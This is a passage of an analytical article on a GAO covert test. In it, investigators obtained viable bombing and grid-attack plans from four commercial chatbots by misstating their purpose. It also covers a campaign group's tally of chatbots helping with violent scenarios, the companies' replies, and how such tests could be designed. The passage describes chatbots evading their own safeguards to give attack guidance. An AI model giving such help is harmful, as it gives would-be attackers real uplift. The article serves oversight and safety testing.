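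A larger test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, was better suited to measuring how often chatbots comply with harmful requests. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, the center's chief executive wrote that most of the chatbots had given guidance on weapons, tactics and choosing targets. AI CERTs, which sells AI training certificates, reports that in what appears to be the same test, researchers ran nine violent scenarios on ten platforms in late 2025. Of the 720 responses, 57 percent gave active help. Claude refused 68 percent of requests, while Perplexity and Meta AI helped in nearly every exchange.

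If the responses were evenly divided, each platform gave 72 responses, enough to distinguish a platform that usually refuses from one that almost never does. GAO's four tests are better evidence of severity, because experts checked whether the plans would work. An assessor would want both kinds of evidence about the same products.

### Hours instead of weeks

The chatbots provided no new information, but GAO says they made the attacks easier by combining existing information into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". This claim of uplift is plausible because a chatbot can answer follow-up questions and fill gaps in a beginner's knowledge far faster than a search engine can.

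All four of GAO's tests used a chatbot, so they don't show how long the same investigators would have taken with a search engine and a library. A bomb squad commander could probably estimate that time sensibly, but GAO didn't measure it.

The 12 hours also exclude the time spent checking the plans. GAO needed site visits and expert interviews to find out which parts were wrong. An attacker would have to do some of this checking too, but couldn't consult a bomb squad commander. Skipping it would save time, but the attack might then fail because of an error such as a misplaced road. The time saved is therefore probably less than the difference between a few hours and several weeks.

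Criminal cases don't settle the question either, because attackers clearly use AI tools but we don't know what they would have managed without them. ASIS notes that the man behind the January 2025 explosion in Las Vegas had used ChatGPT for guidance on explosives. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that, according to the authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings. It also mentions users in Yemen who tried to build missiles with one company's model and failed.

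A proper test would give the same task to two groups, one with a chatbot and one with only a search engine, and have experts grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them. If 30 of 50 people with a chatbot produced a viable plan, compared with 20 of 50 without one, the difference would be 20 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 39 points. Even a study of 100 people could barely show that the chatbot helped, let alone how much. It would also mean asking 100 people to plan an attack, so researchers would probably have to use a harmless task that needs similar skills.

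The lack of a comparison matters more to a government deciding whether to restrict a whole class of models than to a company deciding whether to repair a filter. The government needs to know the exact uplift, but the company doesn't, because its product shouldn't help plan a bombing in any case.

### Four letters and a hearing

All four companies told GAO that they had improved their products since the test. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release, and OpenAI acknowledged that work remained.

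Anthropic gave the most detailed response. It accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request, and said it layers its safeguards because it assumes any single one can fail. It also said it couldn't verify GAO's findings, although ABC News reports that GAO shared them with the companies on request.

The companies are probably right that newer models would do better, but their letters can't prove it. GAO could find out by repeating the test, ideally without announcing when.

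GAO makes no formal recommendations, but it concludes that the technology "can potentially be dangerous" in its current state and that its misuse is a growing risk. This leaves Congress to decide what to do, including whether these harms need their own rules. Neither scenario fits the abilities that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks, because the bomb is not a biological or chemical weapon and the attack on the grid is physical rather than a cyberattack. The EU's code doesn't list either among the four risks that every company must assess. A model could therefore pass its developer's most demanding tests and still have the weakness GAO found.

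Hassan will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027 and has promised that one of its first hearings will be on AI risks and safety. The House had already passed a bill from Representative August Pfluger that would require the Department of Homeland Security to assess every year how terrorist groups use generative AI. The bill was waiting in the same Senate committee when MeriTalk reported on it, before GAO released its findings. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the new Congress begins, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. GAO has also accepted Pfluger's separate request to study malicious uses of AI.

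### Testing with and without permission

GAO tested the products that customers used, with all their filters and account monitoring. The companies couldn't prepare for the test, treat the investigators differently or stop them from publishing. When developers agree to testing, as with CAISI, they often provide a version with reduced safeguards or none. This is a good way to find out what a model can do, but it reveals little about whether the public version would stop an attacker.

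A covert test can also show whether anyone notices it. Japan's guide recommends recording this when a company tests its own product, and it matters even more when the developer doesn't know about the test. GAO's investigators continued until they had a plan from every platform, so any monitoring the companies had didn't stop them before then.

In exchange, GAO gave up almost all access to the inside of the products. The investigators couldn't see the models' reasoning, compare versions with and without safeguards, or tell which layer had failed, so they couldn't explain the deleted conversations. They also had to wait until the models were on sale, whereas CAISI can find a problem before release. When GAO published about seven months after the tests, customers were using newer models.

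Finding a weakness covertly also does not mean that anyone will fix it. The Transportation Security Administration, which screens passengers at US airports, set up a process in 2015 to address weaknesses found in its covert tests. GAO later found that this process had not yet resolved any of them, according to Defense Daily's *GAO Finds Mixed Results In TSA's Covert Testing Efforts*. An AI company can change its product much faster than an airport can, but GAO has no power to require it to.

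GAO's openness is another advantage. It released a 61-page report with the dangerous details removed, so outsiders know more about its four tests than about most of CAISI's evaluations. Both independent testing and testing by agreement can be open or secret, though.

GAO partly combined the two approaches by interviewing the companies after the covert tests. In a future test, investigators could also ask each company for its internal records of their accounts, which would show when its filters were triggered and why they didn't stop the conversation. The result would be just as realistic, because the company would learn of the test only after it was over.

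Repeating the tests would also be feasible. Running both scenarios ten times on all four chatbots would mean 80 runs of 12 hours each. That is 960 working hours, or about six months for one investigator, not counting the expert checks. If all ten runs of one scenario on one chatbot succeeded, the lower bound on the success rate would rise from 5 to 74 percent. If some failed, GAO would have its first evidence of which safeguards work better.
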